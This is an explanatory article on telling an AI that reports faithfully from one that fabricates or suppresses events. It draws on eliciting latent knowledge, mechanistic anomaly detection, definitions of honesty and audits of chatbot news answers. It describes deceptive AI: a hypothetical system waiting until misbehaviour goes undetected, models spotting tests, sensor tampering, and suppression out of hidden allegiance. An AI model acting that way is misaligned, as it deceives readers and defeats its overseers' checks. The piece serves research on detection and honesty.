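# Telling an AI that reports what it observes from one that makes things up when conditions are new

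## What is the AI journalist example, and what problem does it pose?

The AI journalist is a thought experiment from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm. In it, a system that writes news stories from camera footage one day receives footage of an event unlike anything in its training. The system may keep describing what the cameras show, or it may start to invent events or leave them out, and its stories may read equally well either way. The problem is to tell which it is doing, preferably before anyone relies on the stories.

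The example comes from episode 23 of AXRP, an AI safety podcast, released in July 2023. The host, Daniel Filan, was interviewing Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), about a way to catch bad behaviour in an AI without knowing beforehand what the behaviour will look like. Xu's idea was to record the kinds of reasoning an AI uses while it behaves well, and to raise an alarm when it reasons in a new way. He argued that with a million good examples, the alarm could flag everything unfamiliar and still give a false alarm only about once in a million cases, provided that new cases came from the same source as the old ones. Filan, with a recent case in mind, objected that even a steady source sometimes produces something strange.

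On 23 and 24 June 2023 the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, staged a mutiny. As it ended, Bloomberg reported the events in *Wagner leader halts advance to Moscow* (Fortune, 2023). Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, posted a video of himself at what he said were military offices in the southern city of Rostov-on-Don. His forces advanced along the main highway towards Moscow. Late on 24 June he announced that they had come within 200 km of the capital in 24 hours and were turning back.

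Suppose an AI journalist has seen a million ordinary stories and must now report an event unlike any of them. Filan saw two bad options. If an alarm flags the system's unusual behaviour and the operators hold it to its old behaviour, it cannot respond to the news. If the alarm stays silent because unusual events call for unusual responses, it will also stay silent when the unusual response is harmful.

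Xu answered that the alarm should respond to changes in how the journalist works, rather than in what it reports on. If the system looks at its footage, describes what it sees and sends the text to the newspaper, as it always has, the alarm should not go off, however odd the event. He compared this to a system that has learned to add and still uses the same procedure when it receives larger numbers than ever before. The alarm should go off if the system switches to "a different mode of journalism", in which it makes something up, or has some allegiance to Russia and pretends that the coup never happened. Xu admitted that "doing the same thing" was a vague notion, and Filan said that he remained a bit sceptical.

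Xu describes two failures: fabrication, which means reporting an event that the model's evidence does not support, and suppression, which means denying or leaving out an event that the evidence does support. A faithful report states what the model believes happened, based on the evidence it has. Either failure could occur in coverage of the mutiny. According to Fortune, a fuel depot in Voronezh was on fire and the regional governor gave no explanation. A story that blamed saboteurs, without any sign of them in the footage, would be a fabrication. A story about that day's traffic in the Lipetsk region that left out the armed convoys would be a suppression. A faithful report would say that the depot was burning from an unknown cause and that the convoys were on the road.

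### Why good training does not settle the matter

The journalist in the example is a neural network, which is a very long calculation. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a video frame. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights and combines the results, and the last layer produces the words of a story. During training, a program compares each output with the one the developers wanted and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the next output closer. Whatever rules of journalism the network follows come from this training rather than from a programmer, and they are spread across the weights, where people cannot simply read them off.

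The network's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the AI company Anthropic compares them to neural activity in a brain and finds them about as hard to decode. They matter here because a network could produce the same sentence through different processes, and those processes may leave different traces in the activations. Researchers call such a process a mechanism, though they have no agreed formal definition of the term.

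The training distribution is the range of situations from which the developers drew the training examples. For the journalist, it might include elections, floods, football matches and many press conferences. A mercenary column marching on Moscow is outside it, or "out of distribution". The boundary is not sharp, since no two floods are alike. A network handles ordinary variety by learning patterns that hold across many cases, and a well-trained journalist may handle a mutiny in the same way. Training doesn't guarantee this, because it acts on outputs. It favours any setting of the weights that produces the wanted stories on the training examples, and many different rules can produce them.

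Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives a simplified example of the problem. Developers reward a robot for putting strawberries into a metal bucket. The strawberries are the only red things nearby and the bucket is the brightest source of light, so the robot learns to throw red things at lights. This works perfectly until the robot meets a person with a red nose near a street lamp and tries to throw the nose at the lamp.

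For the journalist, the rival rules could be "describe what the footage shows" and "write what the editors will accept as true". The two rules yield the same story on every flood and football match that the editors can check. They yield different stories only when the editors' judgement differs from the footage, which happens only after training is over. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, treat this as a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skill in new conditions but applies it to a goal other than the one its developers trained it for. A journalist that has misgeneralised still writes competent copy, so the problem is hard to detect from its prose. Friedl and colleagues also prove that correct feedback on every training example cannot rule this outcome out if the training method cannot favour one fully capable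 system over another.

Xu described a darker possibility to Filan. A system might constantly check whether it could get away with misbehaving, find throughout training that it could not, and misbehave only once it could. This was hypothetical in 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has since noted that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment, and that reliable testing before release has become harder. This is evidence that models can tell when someone is testing them, which gives developers less reason to rely on a clean test record, though it does not show that models are waiting for an opportunity to misbehave.

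### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) had already worked through a simpler version of the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine a building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond with a vast number of sensors and moving parts. An AI operates the parts. It is built around a predictor, a network that uses the camera's footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict the video the camera would show afterwards. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out whichever plan has a predicted video that looks good to them.

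Many of the plans are too complicated for a person to follow, so the people judging them look only at the picture. A plan that leaves the diamond on its pedestal looks good, but so does one in which a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens, an example from Astral Codex Ten. This is sensor tampering, which means changing what the instruments show without changing the world in the way they indicate. Neyman (2023) describes a modest real case in *Heuristic Arguments*, in which OpenAI tried to train a robot arm to grasp a ball, but the arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the ball.

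Christiano and colleagues base the rest of their argument on the observation that a predictor must somehow take tampering into account to predict correctly what the camera will show afterward. In that sense it "knows" about the photograph, even though the video it predicts shows only a diamond. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report honestly what it knows but its overseers cannot see.

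The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second output that draws on the same internal computation, and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The training questions must come from easy situations, where people are confident of the answer. Christiano and colleagues suggest letting a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is crude enough for everyone to notice. A reporter that learns to answer perfectly in easy cases is then meant to answer honestly in hard ones too.

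At least two reporters would earn that perfect score. The direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The predictor might keep track of what occupies every point in space, while a person thinks in terms like "in the vault", "in the robber's pack" or "out of the country". The direct translator finds the diamond among those points and names the matching place. The other reporter ignores most of what the predictor has worked out. It uses only the video and the list of actions to compute what a person would conclude, and gives that as its answer. Christiano and colleagues call it the human simulator. Friedl and colleagues prefer the wider term evaluation simulator, since the evaluator need not be a person.

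People judge the easy cases correctly, so the two reporters give identical answers and training does not favour either one. If people mislabel even a few examples in a predictable way, training will favour the simulator, which reproduces their mistakes. Once a capable AI runs the vault and tampers in ways that nobody can see, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses this pair of reporters to explain ELK.

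In the vault, the camera misleads and an honest reporter has to contradict it, whereas in Xu's newsroom the cameras work and the story departs from what they show. Both cases depend on a gap between what the model has worked out and what its overseers can check. Editors who watch a few clips out of thousands will judge a story partly by what they expect of Russia. An evaluation simulator might therefore leave out a mutiny the editors wouldn't believe, or invent a battle they would expect after seeing tanks in Rostov. But a journalist with an allegiance to Russia would suppress the mutiny even if the editors would have believed it. So the vault example explains some of the fabrication and suppression, but a remedy aimed only at evaluation simulators would miss the rest.

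### Looking inside, and scoring the result

Researchers can try to look past the published story with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. They might collect the activations for many statements they know to be true or false, then find a set of multipliers that turns those activations into a high number for the true statements and a low one for the false. Some methods don't need the labels. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites work from 2022 that recovered truth-related information from activations this way, in arguing that models often hold relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. That is encouraging for ELK, but a probe that works on familiar statements may fail on an event like the mutiny.

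Xu had in mind a different method, mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), which does not require anyone to locate the truth inside the model. MAD starts from a trusted set of examples on which people know or assume that the model behaves normally. It flags a new output when the model reached that output by a different mechanism than the one it used on the trusted examples.

MAD differs from ordinary outlier detection because it focuses on mechanism, as Christiano explains in Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. A model may handle a bizarre input in its normal way and an innocuous one abnormally. MAD should therefore pass the journalist's faithful story about the mutiny and flag an invented story about a council meeting. A flag need not be a final judgement. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), which tests the method, describes using it to filter out suspect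 episodes or to prompt a closer look. Xu told Filan that the programme's single most likely outcome was that it would yield nothing.

Researchers judge a detector, whatever it measures, by how well its scores separate bad cases from good ones. Suppose a detector gives each story a suspicion score from 0 to 10. Five faithful stories score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, and the 7 is the report of the mutiny. Four fabricated stories score 4, 6, 8 and 9. Someone must then choose the score that sets off the alarm.

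| Alarm goes off at | Fabricated stories caught | Faithful stories flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 6 or more | 3 of 4 | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 8 or more | 2 of 4 | 0 of 5 (0%) |

The last column gives the false positive rate, the share of faithful stories that set off the alarm. Raising the alarm's threshold catches fewer fabrications, and lowering it flags more faithful stories, so no single row describes the detector. The usual summary is the AUROC. Google's *Classification*, a teaching page for developers, defines it as the probability that a detector ranks a random positive case (here, a fabricated story) above a random negative one. The four fabricated and five faithful stories make 20 such pairs, and the fabricated story scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

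The AUROC can overstate how well a detector would work for the journalist, for two reasons. First, Google recommends it for comparing models when good and bad cases are roughly balanced, which they would not be in a working newsroom. If one story in a thousand is a fabrication, an alarm with a false positive rate of 5 per cent will flag about 50 faithful stories for every fabrication it could catch. Second, the score depends on the choice of test cases. Removing the faithful mutiny report from the example raises the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94, although the detector has not changed. If every faithful story in a test is ordinary and every fabrication concerns something strange, a detector that responds only to strangeness can get a perfect score, even though it would flag the first faithful report of a coup.

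## What exactly separates a faithful report from an invented or suppressed one?

To calculate an AUROC for the AI journalist, someone must first sort its stories into faithful ones and bad ones. Checking them against the facts will not do this reliably, because a false story may faithfully describe misleading footage, and a story the model made up may happen to be true.

Something happens, a sensor records it, the model forms a belief from the recording, and then the model writes a report. The last three steps can each fail separately. If someone tapes a photograph over the lens, the recording no longer matches the event. If the model mistakes a military exercise for a mutiny, it forms a false belief from an accurate recording. In either case, the report is false but still faithful if the model writes what it believes. Suppression and, usually, fabrication happen at the last step, when the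 model writes something other than what it believes.

There are at least four possible criteria for a faithful report. A report could count as faithful if it is true (truth), if it matches what the model believes (honesty), if it would have been different given different evidence (tracking), or if the model produced it by the same mechanism as the reports people already trust (mechanism).

### The weather reporter and the jammed wind gauge

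Friedl and colleagues define truth and honesty exactly, using causal influence diagrams, which map what affects what. Circles stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions, and diamonds for the score that training is meant to raise. An arrow between two circles means that one fact influences the other, and the diagram includes probabilities that describe how. An arrow from a circle to a square means that the decision-maker can see that fact when deciding. A fact without such an arrow is latent for the decision-maker, who can only infer it.

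Their example is an AI weather reporter. It receives a question about the weather and measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and all of these have arrows into its answer. Sunshine has no arrow into the answer, because the station does not measure it. But sunshine influences the measurements, so the reporter can make a reasonable guess about it. The developers see only the same measurements, so they cannot directly reward correct answers about sunshine.

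Then the wind gauge jams. It now shows "no wind" whatever the weather, and the reporter learns of the fault. In the diagram, a rule that the reading is always zero replaces the probabilities that linked the reading to the real wind. Friedl and colleagues suppose that the developers check answers against a second station and reward an answer only if it is right about the actual wind. A capable reporter will then stop repeating the gauge's reading and instead estimate the wind from how windy the place usually is or from the other measurements.

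The journalist's diagram has the same shape. An arrow runs from the coup to the footage and another from the footage to the story. No arrow runs directly from the coup to the story, because the journalist sees only footage that a coup would make likely, not the coup itself.

### Truthful answers and honest answers

Friedl and colleagues use two diagrams, one for the world as it is and one for the world as the AI represents it. Truthfulness, their Definition 5, depends only on the real world. If a question asks for the value of a variable Y, the answer y is truthful if and only if Y really has the value y. Honesty, their Definition 6, depends on the AI's own diagram. The answer y is honest if and only if

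Prᴬ(Y = y | pa) ≥ Prᴬ(Y = y′ | pa) for every possible value y′.

Here Prᴬ is a probability in the AI's own diagram, the vertical bar means "given", and pa stands for everything the AI can see when it answers. The formula means that the AI must not consider any other answer more probable than the one it gives. The AI as a whole is honest only if it answers this way every time and in all conditions.

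Consider two football referees who rely on their linesmen to judge offside. The first referee's linesmen are right 99 per cent of the time, but he follows one of their wrong calls. The second referee's linesmen are always right, but he believes they have been bribed, so he disallows a goal they correctly report as onside. Both referees answer honestly, but their answers are false. The first lacked accurate information, while the second had it and misjudged it.

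Truth is therefore a poor criterion for judging a single story, since it would group both referees with a liar. It can still be a good training target. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable AI whose observations determine the answer will be honest exactly when it is truthful. That result may well not cover an AI journalist with partial footage of an unprecedented event, because its observations may not determine what is happening.

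Definition 6 also treats every question as a request for a best guess. Suppose the journalist gives a probability of 40 per cent to a mutiny, 35 per cent to an exercise and 25 per cent to a film shoot. The honest answer is then "It is a mutiny", even though the model puts the probability of that being wrong at 60 per cent. A good editor would want the story to include that doubt. The Voronezh fuel depot raises a similar difficulty, because "unknown" is the faithful answer about the cause of the fire but is not a possible cause. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that a question might instead ask how probable something is, and that the definition of honesty would then have to change.

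### When the honest story contradicts the camera

The numbers in this example are invented. Before looking at any footage, the journalist gives a coup a probability of 0.001, which is odds of 1 to 999. It then sees footage that is 10,000 times more likely if there is a coup than if there isn't. Multiplying the odds by 10,000 gives 10,000 to 999, or about 10 to 1. That is a probability of about 0.91, so the honest answer is that a coup is under way.

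Suppose the journalist learns that someone has taken control of the camera and can make it show anything. The same footage is now as likely without a coup as with one, so the multiplier, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio, falls from 10,000 to 1. The probability of a coup goes back to 0.001, and the honest answer becomes "there is no coup", even though the footage hasn't changed. A journalist that kept describing the footage would be making the same mistake as a weather reporter that kept repeating the reading from a jammed gauge. Reporting what the sensors show is honest only while the model has good reason to trust them.

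A little distrust of the camera is enough to reverse the answer. Suppose a real coup would certainly produce this footage, and there is one chance in a thousand that someone is feeding the camera scenes of a coup whether or not one is happening. A forgery then explains the footage about as well as a coup does, and the probability of a coup is about 0.48. An editor who sees tanks in the footage and reads a story that denies a coup can't tell whether the journalist distrusted the camera or suppressed the event, because the two stories could be identical word for word. The difference is in the model's probabilities, which the editor can't see.

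### Would the story have been different?

The tracking criterion began in philosophy as an attempt to separate knowledge from lucky true belief. Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Philosophers call this condition sensitivity, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) reviews the debate over it. Nozick also required that the person would still believe it in similar circumstances where it was still true. Fred Dretske had published a related account a decade earlier, and later applied the idea to testimony. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* (Adams, Barker and Clarke, 2017) quotes him as writing that we can learn things from people, but "only from people who wouldn't say it unless it were true".

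Nozick's conditions relate beliefs to facts. If we apply them to the model's reports and its evidence instead, violating each condition corresponds to one of the journalist's two failures. If the model would have written its coup story even from footage of an empty road, the story is a fabrication. If the footage shows a coup and the model would still write that the day was quiet, it is suppressing the event.

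Tracking matters because a report can be true and honest without it. With the numbers above, a journalist that receives no footage and writes "no coup today" every day will be right on about 999 days in 1,000. Each story is also honest, because nothing the journalist has seen makes a coup more likely. But the stories are useless as news, because it would write the same thing on the day of a coup. Dretske said something similar about lotteries. If your only reason for believing your ticket will lose is that the odds against it are 99.99 per cent, you do not know it will lose, because you would have the same reason if it were the winner.

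The criterion must also specify how the evidence might have been different. Adams and colleagues describe a boy, Jimmy, who sees a zebra at London Zoo. On their account he knows what it is, because if it had not been a zebra it would have been a giraffe or some other animal that looks different to him. He later sees another zebra at a zoo in Crimea, where there is also a zonkey, a cross between a zebra and a donkey, nearby. This time he does not know, because the animal might have been the zonkey and he could not have told the difference, though his mother, a zoologist, could have. Similarly, a journalist may be able to tell a mutiny from an empty road but not from a military exercise. Its report then tracks whether troops are present, but not whether they are mutinying.

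Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One reason is that it implies that a man with two hands knows he has them but doesn't know that he isn't the handless victim of a demon's flawless illusion. If he were such a victim, he would still believe that he wasn't. Saul Kripke found another odd result in a story about a county full of fake barns. If every fake is green and the one real barn is red, a driver's belief that he sees a red barn is sensitive, but his belief that he sees a barn is not.

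Wolff (1998), in *Philosophical Explanations*, reports a related objection, that on Nozick's account a person can know "p and q" without knowing q. The same thing can happen when a model writes in a news story, "A convoy is on the motorway and nobody has tampered with the cameras." If this sentence were false, it would most likely be because there was no convoy. The model would then have seen an empty road and would not have written the sentence, so the sentence passes a tracking test. The second half fails on its own, because a perfect forgery would leave the model just as confident that the cameras were sound. A tracking test should therefore be applied to each claim in a story separately.

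These objections matter less here than they do for a theory of knowledge. Philosophers have to compare beliefs across imaginary worlds, and they disagree about which worlds are close enough to count. Here the evidence is an input, so developers can edit the convoy out of the journalist's footage, run the model again and compare the two stories. A forgery the model can't detect is not a problem for this test either, because a faithful report only has to follow the evidence the model has.

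The more serious weakness of tracking is that a report can change with the evidence and still be a lie. A model that always reported the opposite of what it believed would change its report whenever the evidence changed its belief. An honest report has to change towards what the model now finds most probable.

### Seven cases

Xu's mechanism criterion also resembles reliabilism, the philosophical view that a true belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot justify it. Dretske liked that such accounts allow frogs and dogs to know things. The fake barns are a problem for this view too. A driver who happens to look at the only real barn is using his eyes as he always does, but he is right by luck. When the surroundings have changed, a familiar process can go wrong or be right only by chance.

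The table applies the four criteria to seven cases. Except in the last row, it assumes that the model produced its trusted stories by looking at footage and describing it.

| Case | What happens | True? | Honest? | Tracks the evidence? | Usual mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful report | The footage shows a real coup. The model believes it and reports it. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honest mistake | An exercise looks like a coup. The model believes there is a coup and reports one. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
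| Tampered camera | There is no coup. The model knows that the coup footage is fake and describes it as real. | No | No | Follows the footage, ignores the warning | Yes |
| Invention | The road is empty and the model believes that all is quiet. It reports a coup, as it would have done whatever the footage showed. | No | No | No | No |
| Suppression | The footage shows a real coup and the model believes it. It reports that there is none. | No | No | No | No |
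| True by luck | As for invention, but a coup is under way out of the camera's view. | Yes | No | No | No |
| Writing what readers expect | The model believes there is a coup, and there is one. It reports the coup only because readers already expect it. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if it has always written this way |

Plain invention and plain denial fail every criterion, so they are hard to deal with for reasons other than the definition. Judging reports by their truth misclassifies the honest mistake and the lucky invention. The other criteria agree with each other on those two cases but differ on the tampered camera and the readers' expectations.

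In the tampered-camera case, the model does what it has always done and produces a fabrication. If it had instead disregarded the fake footage and written that there was no coup, its story would have been true and honest. But an alarm that monitors the model's mechanism might still have gone off if the model had never needed to distrust a camera before. Xu's description of good journalism works only when the footage can be trusted.

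When the journalist writes what readers expect, its story passes Definition 6 only because the readers are right this time. Its method is still dishonest, and its next story may be false. If it wrote this way throughout training, the same method produced its trusted stories, so comparing the mechanism behind this story with the one behind those would reveal nothing unusual.

Of the four, honesty is the best definition of a faithful story because it classifies each story in the table sensibly. Tracking and mechanism are more useful as evidence about future stories. If a model's stories have followed its evidence through many deliberate changes, or if it is still using a process known to be honest, we have some reason to expect its next story to be honest too.

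### Silence and unfamiliar concepts

Definition 6 applies only to answers, so it misses suppression by an AI that chooses what to report. In the set-up of Friedl and colleagues, each question names one variable and the answer must be one of its values, so the AI cannot decline to answer. An AI journalist, however, chooses what to write about. If it believes that a coup is under way and files an accurate story about road works, it has suppressed the coup without giving a dishonest answer. If the editor asked whether there was a coup, the definition would apply, but someone has to think of that question, and nobody is likely to ask about an unprecedented event.

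*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines deception in a way that could cover silence. One party deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other has a false belief about the claim, and the deceiver does not hold that belief. The paper's example is a weak army that defends its position so that the enemy will think it is strong and not attack. A story about road works could also qualify, if the model filed it to keep the coup off the front page and the editor concluded that the day was quiet. However, the definition leaves out suppression that fools nobody, and it requires researchers to establish both what the model intended and what it believed.

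Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and the people who question it divide the world into the same variables. But a model might track vehicles, orders and loyalties without having any one variable for "coup". An editor's question about a coup would then have no exact counterpart in the model, and Friedl and colleagues leave open what an honest answer would be. The problem is likely to be worst for new kinds of event, which people may not have an agreed word for either.

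They also assume that the AI is never mistaken about what it observes. The weather reporter with the jammed gauge meets this condition, because it correctly reads "no wind" on the dial even though the wind is blowing. A journalist that mistook a row of lorries for tanks in its own footage would not meet it.

### Do models have beliefs at all?

Definition 6 compares an answer with a belief, so it applies only if models have beliefs. Some sceptics think they don't. They argue that a large language model, the kind of network that would write the journalist's stories, doesn't really know anything because it works by predicting the next word in a sequence. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favours reproduction rather than truth, yet humans track the truth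 in many areas because doing so is useful. A model might likewise track what is true because that helps it predict text.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for judging whether a model actually does this. A pattern in a model's activations is belief-like to the extent that it is accurate on questions the model should be able to answer, coherent across rephrasings and logical combinations, uniform across subjects, and used in producing the model's output. They look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what people believe do not work well on models. An economist can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a model cannot receive the money and may not be motivated by it.

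The standards are demanding. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that other researchers had trained to read truth from a model's activations. The probes were over 80 per cent accurate on one set of common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when the set also included negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes were evidently detecting something other than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may have no representation that meets their standards, and think it would then be much less useful to talk about models having beliefs.

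Some philosophers require less. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reviews theories of belief, some of which require only certain dispositions to act while others require internal representations, and argues that AI agents built on language models can have beliefs under almost all of them. Friedl and colleagues represent a model's beliefs as a causal diagram without choosing between the theories, and note that no account of belief is universally accepted.

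Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, have since found more structure in models' behaviour than one would expect from Herrmann and Levinstein, who doubted that behaviour alone would reveal stable beliefs. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players in the deception game Werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the models had to predict. They used 16 prompts for each case, some asking for a probability, some asking for a decision, and others offering a bet at stated odds. They then tried to explain all the responses to a case by a single hidden number between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief.

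For the most capable models, a number inferred from some of the responses ranked the remaining ones correctly in 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons. Weaker models were much less predictable. The most capable models' decisions also remained predictable in an area that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting their method.

Other results also suggest that belief in models is a matter of degree. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test designed to separate honesty from accuracy, found that larger models more often give consistent answers to related questions. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models rarely meet a strict formal standard of coherence exactly, and recommends measuring how far they depart from it instead of abandoning the idea of belief. So capable models seem to have something close enough to beliefs for Definition 6 to apply,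 at least on familiar questions.

None of this shows that honesty should be measured against the belief inferred from a model's answers. Smolin and Wilder infer that belief from what models say and choose. If an AI journalist consistently pretended that no coup had happened, its answers could also fit a single hidden number, but that number would describe the pretence. Herrmann and Levinstein raise a similar problem for methods that use a model's internal representations, because a representation of what most Westerners believe can be as coherent as one of what is true.

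It is also unclear whose belief counts, and when. Smolin and Wilder distinguish the underlying model from a particular running copy of it and from a persona that the copy adopts. They also found that models' beliefs shifted meaningfully after the models had reasoned for a while. Suppose the journalist watches the footage, concludes that there is a coup, and then writes several pages of notes in which it persuades itself that the day was quiet, as its readers expect. A story reporting a quiet day would be dishonest if judged by what the journalist believed after watching the footage, but honest if judged by what it believed when it began writing the story.

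## Can checking the published stories settle it?

An editor cannot see what an AI journalist believes, but can compare its story with other sources. Reporters have done this thousands of times with answers from AI assistants, the chatbots that some people now use to follow the news. The assistants work from web pages and training data rather than camera footage, but they raise the same problem, because a wrong answer may be either a mistake or something the assistant made up.

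### What audits of AI news answers find

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest audits. For their report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The broadcasters' journalists then rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added a slant that was not in its source.

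The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, though not all of these problems were false statements. The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31 per cent of answers and includes citing a page that does not support the claim. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, which raised the overall figure considerably. Significant accuracy problems affected 20 per cent of all answers, with nearly the same rate for each of the four assistants.

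The results also depended on the event. The journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 47 per cent of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that assistants often combined articles from different dates into one misleading account. So an assistant can have a good record on settled facts and still do badly on news.

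The BBC compared its part of the results with an earlier round from December 2024 and found that the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51 to 37 per cent. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, though Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still gave the 2025 figures. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* ("How artificial intelligence distorts the news"), reports similar results from a Polish repeat of the study.

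The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* describes a later audit, from May 2026, in which the startup Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI also found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors. If that is right, a polished story should make an editor more suspicious. But Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, which could also have made mistakes.

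A single check can also mislead because assistants are inconsistent. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the main false claims about sensitive civic topics. However, some chatbots presented outdated facts as current, and in a handful of cases a chatbot gave clearly inconsistent answers over time.

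### Telling a mistake from an invention

To tell a mistake from a fabrication, a checker has to find out what evidence the assistant had. The sources an assistant cites are a partial record of that evidence. Copilot, for example, told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Its source was a BBC article from 2006, so this looks like a mistake about dates. Perplexity's answer about a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors looks more like fabrication, because it included two quotations that the BBC could not find in the cited articles or anywhere else.

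Even a quotation that is missing from the cited source may have come from other published reports. ChatGPT wrote that Justin Trudeau, then prime minister of Canada, had called Donald Trump's tariffs a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." But several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, and the journalist who checked the answer thought ChatGPT had probably picked up the phrase from them. If so, ChatGPT carelessly presented their paraphrase as a quotation but did not invent it.

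The EBU and BBC report significant problems with quotations in 12 per cent of the 1,053 answers that contained any. This figure combines invented, altered and misattributed quotations, so it isn't a rate of fabrication.

Some answers fit neither description well. Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that Francis was the current pope and, in the same answer, that he had died on 21 April 2025. It evidently had the information it needed, and there is no obvious reason to invent a living pope while giving the date of his death. Copilot most likely combined two texts without detecting that they conflicted.

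Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* describes a clearer case of invention. Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots every day for a month to list Quebec's five most important news events, with a link for each. Only 311 of the 839 links led to an article, and the chatbots described only 142 of those articles accurately. After searchers found a missing toddler alive, Grok wrote that her mother had abandoned her "in order to go on vacation". Roy said nobody had reported this.

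Roy could reach that conclusion because many reporters had covered the search for the toddler. If an AI journalist had the only cameras on a road outside Rostov, its story about a convoy would also contain claims nobody else had reported, and they might all be true.

### Denying an event that has just happened

On 3 January 2026 the United States attacked Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) quotes ChatGPT's answer: "That didn't happen." Perplexity answered that no credible reporting supported the question's premise and that any sensational claims probably came from misinformation. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reproduces Wired's note that it used the free, default versions. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with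 breaking news* reports that Claude and Google's chatbot handled the question correctly.

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior", because the training data for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center, writing in CJR, disagreed. They put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January and got a correct answer, because this time it searched the web. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so they concluded that ChatGPT had failed to search when it needed to. A spokesman for Perplexity said its error occurred because the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and devoted fewer resources to it.

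On this account, ChatGPT did not suppress the event, because it had no evidence of the capture. Foreign troops rarely capture presidents, so "no" may well have been its best guess, which would make the answer honest under Friedl and colleagues' definition. It was still a bad answer, because ChatGPT stated the denial as a fact and, according to Marcus, suggested that sensational headlines or social media had confused the user. It could have replied that it had no information from after September 2024.

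Gemini made a similar mistake in the EBU and BBC audit. Two NASA astronauts had spent more than nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days because their spacecraft malfunctioned. When asked in Finnish why astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini answered that they hadn't been, and that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. It gave a similar answer in Portuguese. This question was among those that caused the fewest problems overall, so someone who looked only at the average would not see that Gemini had denied a real event.

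Assistants rarely admit that they do not know. In the same audit, they declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. The EBU and BBC cite OpenAI research that suggests this happens because training and testing reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty.

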